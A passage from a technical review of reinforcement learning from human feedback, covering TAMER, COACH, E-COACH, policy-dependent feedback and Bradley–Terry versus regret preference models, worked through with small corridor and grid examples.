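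VI-TAMER in the continuing version did best. It beat VI-TAMER in the episodic version on all three measures: how many agents reached the goal at least ten times, how many episodes they finished, and how soon they first reached the goal. Its lead over aVI-TAMER in the continuing version was less certain, as only the time to first reach the goal differed significantly at the 0.05 level.

In the episodic version, however, the weaker planner, aVI-TAMER, did better than VI-TAMER. More of its agents reached the goal ten times (p = 0.0365). They also finished more episodes, though this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.0615), and the time to first reach the goal did not differ reliably.

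The likely explanation is that an episodic agent at γ = 0.99 often has the wrong learning objective. If the trainer's reward contains a positive circuit worth more than the goal, a good planner finds the circuit and stays in it. A planner that looks mainly at nearby states may miss it and reach the goal instead. Knox and Stone suspect this but did not check whether the VI-TAMER agents that failed were in such circuits. If they are right, improving the planner without changing the learning objective can make the agent worse at its task.

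The pit may also have helped aVI-TAMER by acting as an intermediate destination. An agent that fell into it gained experience and feedback in a new part of the maze, some of it on the way to the goal. Knox and Stone had predicted that the pit would give the continuing version a larger advantage with the local planner, but they did not find this.

### What Knox and Stone recommend

Knox and Stone recommended that, if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or treat the task as continuing, even when dividing it into episodes seems more natural. They expected that trainers might want to teach such tasks in any environment rich enough for many different tasks. They advised myopic learning for practical applications at the time, because large problems would probably force the agent to favour nearby states. They recommended non-myopic learning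 for research, where they expected the greatest long-term gains.

The advice to look far ahead therefore depends on the planner as well as on γ. The clear successes at γ = 0.99 came from an agent that knew the effects of its actions and could update every state between moves. Poole and Lee leave open whether the results would hold in more complex environments or with non-linear models of human feedback. VI-TAMER's reward model was linear and had one main feature for each cell, which would not be possible in a task with camera images, for example.

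### Later work

One way to reduce the problem with nearby states is to show the agent the route first. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) used a 30-cell grid world and a planner based on UCT. A person steered the agent from the start to the goal once. The program then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, and used that function as the starting point for its model of human reward. After that, the trainer corrected the agent with ordinary feedback.

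The experiments used discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. At every value, agents that began with a demonstration needed less feedback and fewer steps to learn a best route than agents that began without one, and the reductions were largest at γ = 0.99. At 0.9 and 0.99, agents with a demonstration needed three or four episodes instead of five to eight. They also needed less training as γ rose, which suggests that looking ahead helps once the agent has some idea of the rewards near the goal.

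The evidence is preliminary because one of the researchers did all the training, with ten runs per method and discount factor. That trainer also behaved unlike most participants in earlier studies. Without demonstrations, only 18 to 25% of the feedback was positive, so these runs are weak evidence of how well the method would work with trainers who praise often.

Later studies that use TAMER do not always use its planning version. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) describe VI-TAMER as part of a general TAMER framework but set γ = 0 in their experiment. They analysed data from 498 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam who trained agents to play a version of Super Mario. The agents learned only from key presses, and the researchers later tested whether a program could predict that feedback from video of the trainers' faces. They also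 describe face valuing, an earlier system by Veeriah and colleagues that learned to predict discounted future reward from facial expressions. Its preliminary results came from a single, well-trained user who taught it to select a grip.

More recent examples are also myopic. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which examines how tone of voice can help teach an agent, runs TAMER with γ = 0. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children teach a robot through TAMER, and the program treats each "good" or "bad" as an immediate evaluation.

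Other current systems combine live feedback with standard reinforcement learning, but they also use a programmed reward. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) turns a person's continuous ratings into frequent rewards for the agent. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which builds on this system, GUIDE adds these ratings to an occasional reward from the task, and a learned model supplies the ratings after the person leaves. Success with this method does not show that an agent can plan on human reward alone, because the task reward also indicates what counts as success.

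Published work from 2025 and 2026 offers no clear example of an agent that learns far-sightedly from live human reward alone. Knox and Stone's question of how to do so in large environments remains largely open, possibly in part because some researchers no longer treat a trainer's signals as rewards to add up. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that change an agent's reward during learning, treats human feedback as closer to an advantage than to a reward, because trainers tend to reward improvement over the agent's current behavior.

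## What if feedback depends on how the agent behaves now?

A trainer who rewards improvement will praise an action while it is new and stop once it has become routine. Her feedback is policy-dependent, because the signal for an action changes with the agent's current behaviour. TAMER and the other methods that learn a fixed reward, value or label for each action cannot represent this change.

### The same step after three histories

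MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback of this kind. They asked Mechanical Turk participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green cells, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−50) through "do nothing" (0) to treats (+50).

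The researchers fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. For the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group, and in the third it was alright in every group. The researchers compared the responses to the first step of the third episode, which was the same move from the same cell in all three groups.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
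|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The group that had seen a bad dog differed from each of the other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other.

A fixed reward function assigns one number to the move, so the three averages should differ only by chance. Optimal action values, correctness labels and optimal advantages fail for the same reason. The action value under the current policy, Qπ, does change with the agent's behaviour, but in the wrong direction, since a trainer who reported it would praise the move more as the agent improved. In the corridor, going right from A is worth about 7.12 to the agent that tosses a coin and 9 to the agent that always goes right, because the better agent earns a higher return from B.

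The advantage over current behaviour correctly predicts the direction of the feedback, because an alright step is better than what a bad dog usually does and worse than what a good dog usually does. But for the dog that had been alright all along, the advantage of doing the same again is 0, whereas participants gave −18.3. They may have compared the dog with how well it should have been doing by then, since the instructions asked for the fastest route.

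The evidence that the step earned praise after bad behaviour is also weaker than the evidence that the groups differed. The result only just passed a one-sided test (Z = 1.71) and would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The mean is far below the median, so some participants must have punished the step even after bad behaviour. Calling a dog "bad" may also have lowered people's expectations by itself.

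### How praise fades

Suppose the agent in the corridor goes right with probability p in both cells. With two actions, the advantage of going right from B is

Aπ(B, right) = (1 − p) × [Qπ(B, right) − Qπ(B, left)]

As p approaches 1, the first factor shrinks to 0 and the praise goes with it.

| How often the agent goes right | Advantage of right in B | Advantage of left in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +8.38 | −0.93 |
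| 50% | +2.09 | −2.09 |
| 75% | +0.67 | −2.02 |
| 90% | +0.22 | −1.95 |
| 100% | 0 | −1.90 |

Punishment does not fade in the same way. A well-trained agent makes fewer mistakes, but a mistake still brings a penalty of about 1.9.

With more than two actions, a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage may praise an action and later punish it. MacGlashan and colleagues show this with a state that offers a bad, a middling and a best action. If these actions have values of 5, 8 and 10 and the agent nearly always takes the bad one, the middling action has an advantage of about +3. Once the agent has learned the best action, that advantage falls to about −2. Advise treats signals as noisy correctness labels, so one "right" and one later "wrong" would cancel out.

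Animal trainers learn to give feedback like this on purpose. They praise a good action less as it becomes a habit, respond more strongly to larger changes in behavior, and reward a mediocre action until the animal can do better. Reducing praise over time also saves effort, because the trainer can stop giving feedback without announcing that training is over.

### Do people really give advantages?

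Several earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they get tired. In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox, Stone and colleagues (2012) programmed an agent to act worse when its trainer's feedback became less frequent, and found that mistakes can bring more feedback. Fatigue alone does not easily explain why trainers who have gone quiet can still respond to mistakes.

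Older recordings contain more praise than the advantage reading implies. In any state, the advantages of the agent's actions average to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each one. At 90% in the table above, for example, 0.9 × 0.22 and 0.1 × 1.95 both come to about 0.2. A trainer who gave exact advantages would therefore give about as much praise as punishment in total, yet almost all the Tetris and Mountain Car trainers in Knox and Stone's analysis gave more praise. A trainer who compares an improving agent with how it behaved a few minutes ago will see mostly progress, which could explain part of the surplus. But it does not easily explain the Tetris trainers who kept praising agents that had hardly learned anything.

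*Pref-GUIDE* offers more recent, indirect evidence. Its experiments reused live ratings from 50 people who had guided agents in three video games. The same person often gave very different ratings to moments that looked almost identical but were at least 100 time steps apart. The researchers concluded that people's standards shift during training, and they compared ratings only within windows of ten ratings, or about five seconds. They counted a difference of less than 5% of the rating range as a tie. When they removed the windows, the agents performed worse.

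Inconsistent ratings fit policy-dependent feedback, but fatigue and inattention would also produce them. Each rated example consisted of three images showing only part of the game, so two moments that looked alike may have differed in ways that mattered to the person. The study also did not check whether ratings fell as the agent improved, as they would if feedback reflected the advantage.

Other studies address related questions. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) examines how errors affect the detail and richness of people's feedback and the time they spend teaching. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes ratings generated without a person, based on how far behaviour falls short of an expert model. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), people's comparisons also fit an advantage, but it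 is the optimal one, which stays the same as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, still cites the 2017 dog experiment for the claim that feedback depends on the policy.

### COACH: the trainer as critic

MacGlashan and colleagues based COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the interpretation of feedback as an advantage. COACH uses the human trainer as the critic, in place of the learned value function that evaluates each action in an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters θ.

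The derivation starts from the policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 1999. It gives the direction in which to change θ to increase ρ, the expected return from the start:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Qπ(s, a)

Here ∇π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. The weight d(s) measures how often the agent visits s, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ.

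An agent can't add up all states and actions while it is acting, since it sees one at a time. Multiplying and dividing by π(a | s) solves this:

Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Qπ(s, a) = Σₐ π(a | s) × [∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] × Qπ(s, a)

The right-hand side is an average over the actions that the agent takes. The program can therefore make a small update after each move, using the trainer's feedback f in place of Qπ and a learning rate α:

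θ ← θ + α × [∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] × f

Dividing by π(a | s) compensates for the fact that the agent tries likely actions more often.

Feedback equal to the advantage gives the same average update as feedback equal to Qπ. The two differ by Vπ(s), which is the same number for every action in the state. Subtracting any such number v(s) changes the average update by

Σₐ ∇π(a | s) v(s) = v(s) × ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = v(s) × ∇1 = 0

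because the probabilities always sum to 1.

In cell B of the corridor, suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of going right to p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the agent currently tosses a coin. The bracket in the update is then +0.5 for going right and −0.5 for going left. With a learning rate of 1, the changes in θ are:

| Feedback | After going right | After going left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
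| Action value (10 and 5.83) | +5.00 | −2.91 | +1.04 |
| Advantage (+2.09 and −2.09) | +1.04 | +1.04 | +1.04 |

When updates use action values, a single move to the left makes going left more likely, and the updates are correct only on average over many moves. Using advantages instead makes every move lead to the same correct update, which is a considerable benefit because a trainer has little time to wait for averages to settle.

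If a trainer is generally friendly and adds the same bonus to her signals for every action in a state, the average update also stays the same, provided each signal affects only the action it refers to. For the same reason, misjudging how well the agent usually does in that state doesn't change the average update, but ranking the actions wrongly does.

The trainer cannot see the policy, so she has to estimate it from the agent's behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the policy converges if the feedback equals Qπ or Aπ on average, but only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

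The proof also assumes that the agent samples its actions at random according to its policy. Arumugam and colleagues report that both COACH and their own Deep COACH always take the most likely action instead, because people find it hard to judge an agent that behaves erratically. This could leave an agent stuck in a bad habit. If it always goes left in B, the advantage of going left is 0, so a trainer who gives exact advantages gives feedback of 0, which doesn't correct the agent. The participants who gave −18.3 to the dog whose behavior stayed alright strayed further from the advantage, but their feedback would help such an agent more.

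### Where γ has gone

An ordinary critic judges a move by the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

δ is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. If V is accurate, δ equals the advantage on average. For going right from A under the coin-tossing policy, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 7.91 − 6.47 ≈ 0.65. The agent needs the reward, its own value function and γ to calculate δ.

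COACH needs none of them, because the trainer's signal replaces δ. The discount factor still matters, because Qπ and Vπ both depend on γ, so a trainer who reports an advantage has already decided how much future reward counts. For the same move from A, the advantage is 0 at γ = 0, 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and 0.10 at γ = 0.99.

The designer can neither read nor set the trainer's γ. In the corridor, this γ changes the size of this signal but not whether it is praise or punishment, as long as γ is between 0 and 1. In other tasks it can reverse the signal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must choose once between two routes. Going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, and going right gives 10 and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, which exceeds 10 when γ is above 0.6. If the agent currently chooses by coin toss, a trainer with γ = 0.9 should give +1.5 for going left, while one with γ = 0.4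 should give −1.

### E-COACH puts γ back

Because trainers may not give advantages, Shah and colleagues looked for a version of COACH that would also work with immediate rewards and with correctness labels. Their algorithm, E-COACH (episodic COACH), counts the steps t since the start of the episode and makes two changes:

trace ← trace + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α × γᵗ × f × trace

The trace no longer decays, so each signal affects every earlier move in the episode. The factor γᵗ makes later signals count less.

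Suppose the agent in the corridor goes right twice and the trainer gives the immediate rewards, 0 and 10. The first signal changes nothing. When the second arrives, t is 1 and the trace contains both moves, so each receives 0.9 × 10 = 9. REINFORCE, an established algorithm, would weight the first move by its return, 9, and the second by γ times its return, which is also 0.9 × 10 = 9. Shah and colleagues show that the two algorithms agree in general. E-COACH therefore increases the discounted return and converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where progress can stall before reaching an optimum.

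With advantage feedback, E-COACH credits earlier moves with the advantages of later ones. This does not change the average update, because the later advantages average to zero whatever the earlier move was. For instance, if the coin-tossing agent goes right from A, the next signal is equally likely to be +2.09 or −2.09. However, the later signals add noise to each update.

Shah and colleagues object that the original COACH acts as if γ were 1 when the trainer gives immediate rewards. In the example with two routes, it would go left for a total of 14 even if the task's γ were 0.4, in which case going right is better. Their description is exactly right if λ, the decay factor of the eligibility trace, is 1. With a smaller λ, COACH credits the first move on the left route with 4 + 10λ, so λ discounts later rewards in place of γ. Setting λ to 0.4 would lead the agent to go right.

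The other part of their objection concerns the weights d(s), and lowering λ does not address it. COACH gives an update at step 10 as much weight as one at step 0, although the discounted objective gives the later update less. This matters most when the same parameters control behaviour in several states, and improving behaviour in one state makes it worse in another. If the policy can set the action probabilities in each state separately, the weights mainly affect how quickly it learns in each state. Shah and colleagues accept that COACH should converge under advantage feedback.

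At γ = 0.9, the factor γᵗ gives a signal at step 50 about 0.5% of the weight of a signal at the start. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds reaches step 50 in less than two seconds, so either the trainer would have to restart the episode constantly or γ would have to be very close to 1.

### Correctness labels when the episode ends

Shah and colleagues treat correctness labels as the rewards of a second MDP with the same states and actions. As in the argument for Q-learning, each wrong move removes a term from an infinite sum of labels, so the intended policy is the best one in the second MDP. A policy close to it will also do well in the original task.

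In the corridor, the sum ends when the agent enters G. At γ = 0.9, going back and forth between A and B earns more than entering G. The intended policy is therefore no longer the best in the second MDP, so the proof does not apply.

E-COACH would move in the wrong direction from the start. If the agent chooses between left and right by tossing a coin, going right from B brings a label of 1 and ends the episode. Going left brings no label but leads to A, where the agent can expect labels worth about 2.09, or 1.88 when discounted back to B. The average update in B therefore makes going left more likely.

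The proof does work if the goal G leads back to the start, or if the agent keeps receiving 1s after reaching it. In the corridor, a γ below about 0.618 also prevents the problem. Even in these cases, Shah and colleagues' bound on the loss in the original task assumes that E-COACH gets close to a best policy for the labels. Convergence to a local optimum does not guarantee this.

The original COACH with λ = 0 avoids the loop, because each label affects only the move it belongs to. The same setting prevents it from learning anything in A from immediate rewards. The following outcomes are for agents that start by tossing a coin, with γ = 0.9 for the task:

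| Feedback in the corridor | COACH with λ = 0 | E-COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards | Learns only in B | Goes right in both cells | Learns only in B |
| Labels of 1 and 0 | Goes right in both cells | Goes back and forth | Goes right in both cells |
| Current advantages | Goes right in both cells | Goes right in both cells | Goes right if its predictions keep up |

Shah and colleagues' simulations looked more favourable. Q-learning had coped with all three kinds of feedback on the 10-by-10 grid, and E-COACH did too, in ten runs of 150 episodes. In MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations, Q-learning failed with correctness labels because it avoided ending the episode. Their agent had γ = 0.99 and received +1 for each correct move and +5 at the goal. One cell away from the goal, stepping back and forth was worth about 50, far more than entering it. The results may differ because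 the studies used different discount factors or treated the goal differently, so E-COACH's success on the larger grid does not show that the proof holds for tasks that end.

### COACH and TAMER on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also taught a TurtleBot five behaviours with the same COACH settings. Each took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked:

- approach a ball when it is far away and back off when it is near;
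- back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far;
- follow the ball;
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
- go to the cylinder, after following the ball there during training.

TAMER learned the first three but neither of the last two, which the trainer had built from simpler behaviours. To teach the robot to go back and forth, for example, the trainer first taught it to approach the ball and turn away, then to do the same with the cylinder. After the second part, TAMER had forgotten some of the first, and the robot drifted off course when it should have returned to the ball.

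The researchers attribute this to TAMER treating feedback as examples of a fixed quantity, and they built a case to demonstrate it. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay, pressing the reward key many times in quick succession, and then taught it to move forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it moved forward.

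TAMER moves its prediction towards the latest label. Suppose it predicts 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If the person then presses +1 once for staying, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers that prediction to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, and moving forward now looks better. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal for staying makes staying more likely.

This failure depends on the setup. The researchers used aggregate labels, but with individual labels, which never exceed the value of a single press, another +1 would not have lowered the prediction. The robot's features also linked situations with one object to the situation with both objects. In the corridor, where a program can store each move separately, praise for going right can fade to 0 without harm as long as going left has a negative prediction.

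The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used fading praise and stronger signals for larger improvements. COACH can benefit from both strategies, while TAMER is poorly suited to the first. The study shows that a skilled trainer can teach a robot quickly with COACH, but it gives little evidence of how the two methods would compare when ordinary users do the training.

Simulations in the same paper test TAMER more fairly. An agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid while avoiding a row of penalty cells, and the researchers ran each combination of method and feedback 99 times. When the feedback mainly labelled correct moves, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the feedback was the task's immediate rewards, TAMER sometimes failed to learn, and COACH with λ = 0 also did poorly. Raising λ to 0.9 let COACH learn reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.

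COACH did best when the feedback was the current advantage. TAMER's typical run caught up after about ten episodes, but 29% of its runs never improved in 100 episodes. These failures may not have the same cause as the unlearning on the robot. According to the paper's formula, the simulated TAMER added each signal to a running total instead of correcting a prediction, so weak praise could never lower an action's score. Shah and colleagues argue that a TAMER agent should be able to handle advantage feedback if its model keeps up as the advantages change, because the action with the highest current advantage is still the one to choose.

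## What do comparisons reveal about value and discounting?

A trainer who gives numerical rewards has to decide how much a good move is worth and then use the same scale consistently, which people find difficult. A designer can instead ask a person, the rater, to pick the better of two short clips of behaviour, and have a program infer the rewards from those choices. The program needs a preference model, a formula for how likely each choice is, given the rewards in the two clips. The formula affects whether the program learns a reward or an advantage, and whether the rater's choices contain any information about the discount factor γ.

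### From choices to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train agents in video games and simulated robot tasks. Raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each, then said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, one process fitted a reward model to the answers and another trained the agent on the model's predicted rewards. With 700 human answers per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, though each result with human answers came from a single run.

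The preference model was the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the partial returns of the two clips, here the sums of the predicted rewards in each, then

P(rater chooses clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one segment to another depends only on the difference between their partial returns. It is 50% when the returns are equal, 73% when the first segment's return is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

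The program fits the rewards by minimising the average of −log P over the choices people made. Suppose all predicted rewards in the corridor start at 0, and a rater comparing the two possible moves from B chooses "right". The model gave this choice a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. With a learning rate of 1, the program raises the reward for going right to 0.5 and lowers the reward for going left to −0.5. The model now gives this choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31.

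This formula contains no γ. Suppose that in one three-step clip the agent goes straight from A to G and waits there, and in another it bumps into the wall first. Both clips contain a single reward of 10, so the model predicts a 50% chance for each. With γ = 0.9, the partial returns would be 9 and 8.1, and the faster clip would have a 71% chance. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that leaving out discounting amounts to assuming that people do not care when something happens within a clip. They add that using explicit discounting or inferring the person's discount function would also be reasonable. The omission may matter little in short clips. With 25 steps and γ = 0.99, the last step still counts 79% as much as the first.

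### What happens after the clip ends

A larger problem is that partial return leaves out everything outside the clip. Going right from A and going left from A both have a partial return of 0, so the model predicts that raters will choose between them at random. Yet anyone who knows where the goal is would prefer going right.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far the moves in a clip fall short of optimal ones:

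regret = Σₜ γᵗ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σₜ γᵗ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

P(rater chooses clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

In A, going right has a regret of 0 and going left has a regret of 0.9, so this model predicts that raters choose "right" 71% of the time. The percentage depends on the scale of the rewards. If the goal were worth 100, the regrets would differ by 9 and raters would almost never choose "left".

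Without chance events, the values of the states in the middle of a clip cancel out, and for a clip of n steps

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + γⁿ V*(end)]

Regret therefore takes account of the situation in which a clip begins and the one in which it ends. Clips of two moves from A show what this adds:

| Moves | Final position | Partial return (γ = 0.9) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | G | 9 | 0 |
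| left, right | B | 0 | 0.9 |
| right, left | A | 0 | 1.71 |
| left, left | A | 0 | 1.71 |

Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips, one that ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall and one in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first clip because the car has not hit anything yet.

The two models also give different results when luck is involved. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret because buying the ticket was a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The regret model also assumes that raters recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible for tasks they do not know well.

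### Which model fits people's choices?

Knox and colleagues tested both models with Mechanical Turk participants, who first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost one or two dollars, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

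The regret model predicted the answers better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 on answers it had not been fitted to, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for tossing a coin. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicts single answers well. This is partly because no model can achieve a loss below 0.69 on an answer of "same". Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that led to a better position, which partial return alone cannot explain.

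The gap between the models may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two disagree. They also kept data from only 50 of the 143 participants, excluding 58 for poor answers to questions about the task and 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining participants therefore understood the task unusually well, as the regret model requires.

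The regret model's better fit mattered mainly when an agent was trained on few answers. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model did, while with about 180 or more, both always did. But the partial return model's success depended on extra pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to help it. Without those pairs, it produced policies worse than acting at random.

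Some results from Christiano and colleagues also suggest that raters look beyond the clip. In Enduro, a racing game, raters tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one trained on the game's own score. But robots also sometimes did slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one when a program gave the answers strictly by partial return. A learned reward can therefore be easier to learn from than the true reward even if the answers involve no foresight.

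Partial return has remained common because it is much simpler to compute. To calculate regret, the program needs the optimal values for a reward function that it is still learning, and those values change with every update. Knox and colleagues estimated them from a set of policies prepared in advance, a method that is harder to use in complex tasks. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still calls Bradley–Terry preferences a standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

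### When a program takes advantages for rewards

If people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by partial return, the program learns optimal advantages, which its designer may mistake for rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* explains that the two models have the same form when there is no discounting inside the clip. Each assigns a number to every move, adds up the numbers in each clip and compares the sums, so fitting those numbers to regret-based choices produces optimal advantages.

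Treating optimal advantages as rewards does surprisingly little harm. They are never above 0, so no policy can have a return above 0, and an agent gets 0 only by always choosing a best move. The agent's own γ therefore doesn't affect which policy is best, though the rater's γ has already shaped the advantages.

In 100 small grid worlds, a Q-learning agent needed less experience when rewarded with the learned advantages than with the true reward. It would be simpler still to take the highest-scoring move in each state, as TAMER does, because that requires no further learning. In all these experiments, a program following the regret model gave the answers, so the results show what happens if people choose by regret, not how often they do.

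### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

The result assumes that the program learns the advantages exactly, but comparisons between clips of equal length leave a constant undetermined. If the program adds c to the number for every move, both clips gain the same amount, so neither the difference between the clips nor the predicted choices change. The program therefore cannot learn from any number of such comparisons whether the best move from A is worth 0 or 2.

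In a task that ends, the constant can change the best policy, for the same reason that general friendliness can. Suppose the program has learned the advantages in the corridor plus 2:

| Move | Optimal advantage | Learned number |
|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0 | 2 |
| A, left | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| B, right | 0 | 2 |
| B, left | −1.9 | 0.1 |

With γ = 0.9, going right twice returns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, while staying in A forever returns 1.1/(1 − 0.9) = 11. Going back and forth between A and B also returns 11. The agent therefore avoids the goal, even though all the comparisons it learned from favoured moving towards the goal. At this γ, any constant above about 1.11 has the same effect. An agent that takes the highest number in each cell still goes right, because the constant does not change the ranking of the moves.

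The designer can determine the constant by letting clips continue after the task has ended and setting the reward for those extra steps to 0. Suppose a rater compares two clips of two steps each. In the first, the agent goes right from B and then waits in G. In the second, it goes right twice from A. Both have a regret of 0, so a rater who follows the regret model is indifferent. The learned numbers add up to c for the first clip and c + γc for the second, which are equal only if c = 0 (or γ = 0).

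In tests on 30 small grid worlds, adding such steps moved the highest learned number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. According to the main text of *Learning Optimal Advantage*, this greatly improved agents that treated the numbers as rewards and hardly affected agents that simply chose the action with the highest number. A figure caption in the paper reverses these two results.

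The remaining errors can still produce loops with a positive total learned reward. The researchers compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs, and their performance differed in only 75. In 73 of these, the total learned reward of the best loop predicted which agent did better. When that total was positive, the agent that added up rewards avoided ending the task, and when it was negative, that agent sought an ending. Either behavior could help or hurt, depending on whether the task should end.

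Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing episodes of variable length. In the robot tasks, they replaced endings such as the robot falling over with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the video games, they hid the end of each life and game from the agent. They explain that the end of an episode gives away information about the task, and they wanted human answers to be the only guidance. Their change also makes a constant added to the reward harmless, because every policy then collects it for the same length of time. Knox and colleagues suspect that other researchers also use episodes of fixed length partly because partial return gives poor results in tasks of variable length.

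### Learning the policy without a reward

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the constant in another way. They use a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a weight α. The optimal policy then has a simple relation to the optimal advantage:

π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α), or equivalently A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

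This method replaces the advantage in the regret model with α log π. A clip's score becomes the discounted sum of α log π over its moves, and the program adjusts the policy until these scores predict the raters' choices. Training requires no reward model, value function or practice in the environment.

Suppose raters compare the two moves from A and choose "right" 71% of the time. With α = 1, the policy that fits these answers goes right with probability 0.71 and left with probability 0.29. The implied advantages are log 0.71 ≈ −0.34 and log 0.29 ≈ −1.24. Adding 2 to both would make the probabilities about 5.2 and 2.1, which is impossible because the probabilities in every state must sum to 1. This requirement fixes the constant.

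Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using labels from a program that estimated regret. When the robot learned from numerical descriptions of the state and each clip appeared in only one comparison, the method outperformed earlier methods on five of the six tasks. Those earlier methods included P-IQL, which learns a reward model first and then a policy. When the robot learned from camera images, the new method ran about 1.6 times as fast as P-IQL, but with few comparisons per clip the two performed about equally well on most tasks.

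The results with human answers were mixed. The method scored 109 to P-IQL's 89 on a benchmark with a simulated hopping robot, but 48 to P-IQL's 72 on one with a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the answers for the walking robot did not follow regret, because a single person gave them by following rules planned in advance. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method and repeats the criticism of the partial return model.

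### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Instead of looking for a formula that fits people, a designer can try to make people fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this without changing what the raters want:

- showing raters the partial return or regret of each clip;
- training them to judge by one of these quantities;
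- changing only the question that they answer.

Showing raters the numbers made their choices follow the intended model closely, and so did training. Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Training is usable in practice, but when participants had to apply it in a new task, their choices no longer followed one of the models. The researchers suspect that applying the training was too tiring. Changing the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

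This approach has an advantage even if researchers learn to describe human choices perfectly, because the formula that describes people best may not be the easiest to learn from. But the choice of target also determines what information the raters' answers can contain. Raters who learn to judge single moves in the corridor by partial return should become indifferent between the moves from A. The agent must then use a γ to plan from the reward at G, whereas raters who judge by regret do that planning themselves.

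Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe earlier studies in which raters changed their responses, sometimes against their own judgement, because they believed a system would learn from their answers. They conclude that human choices are better treated as answers to a survey than as direct observations of stable preferences.

### Can γ be inferred from choices?

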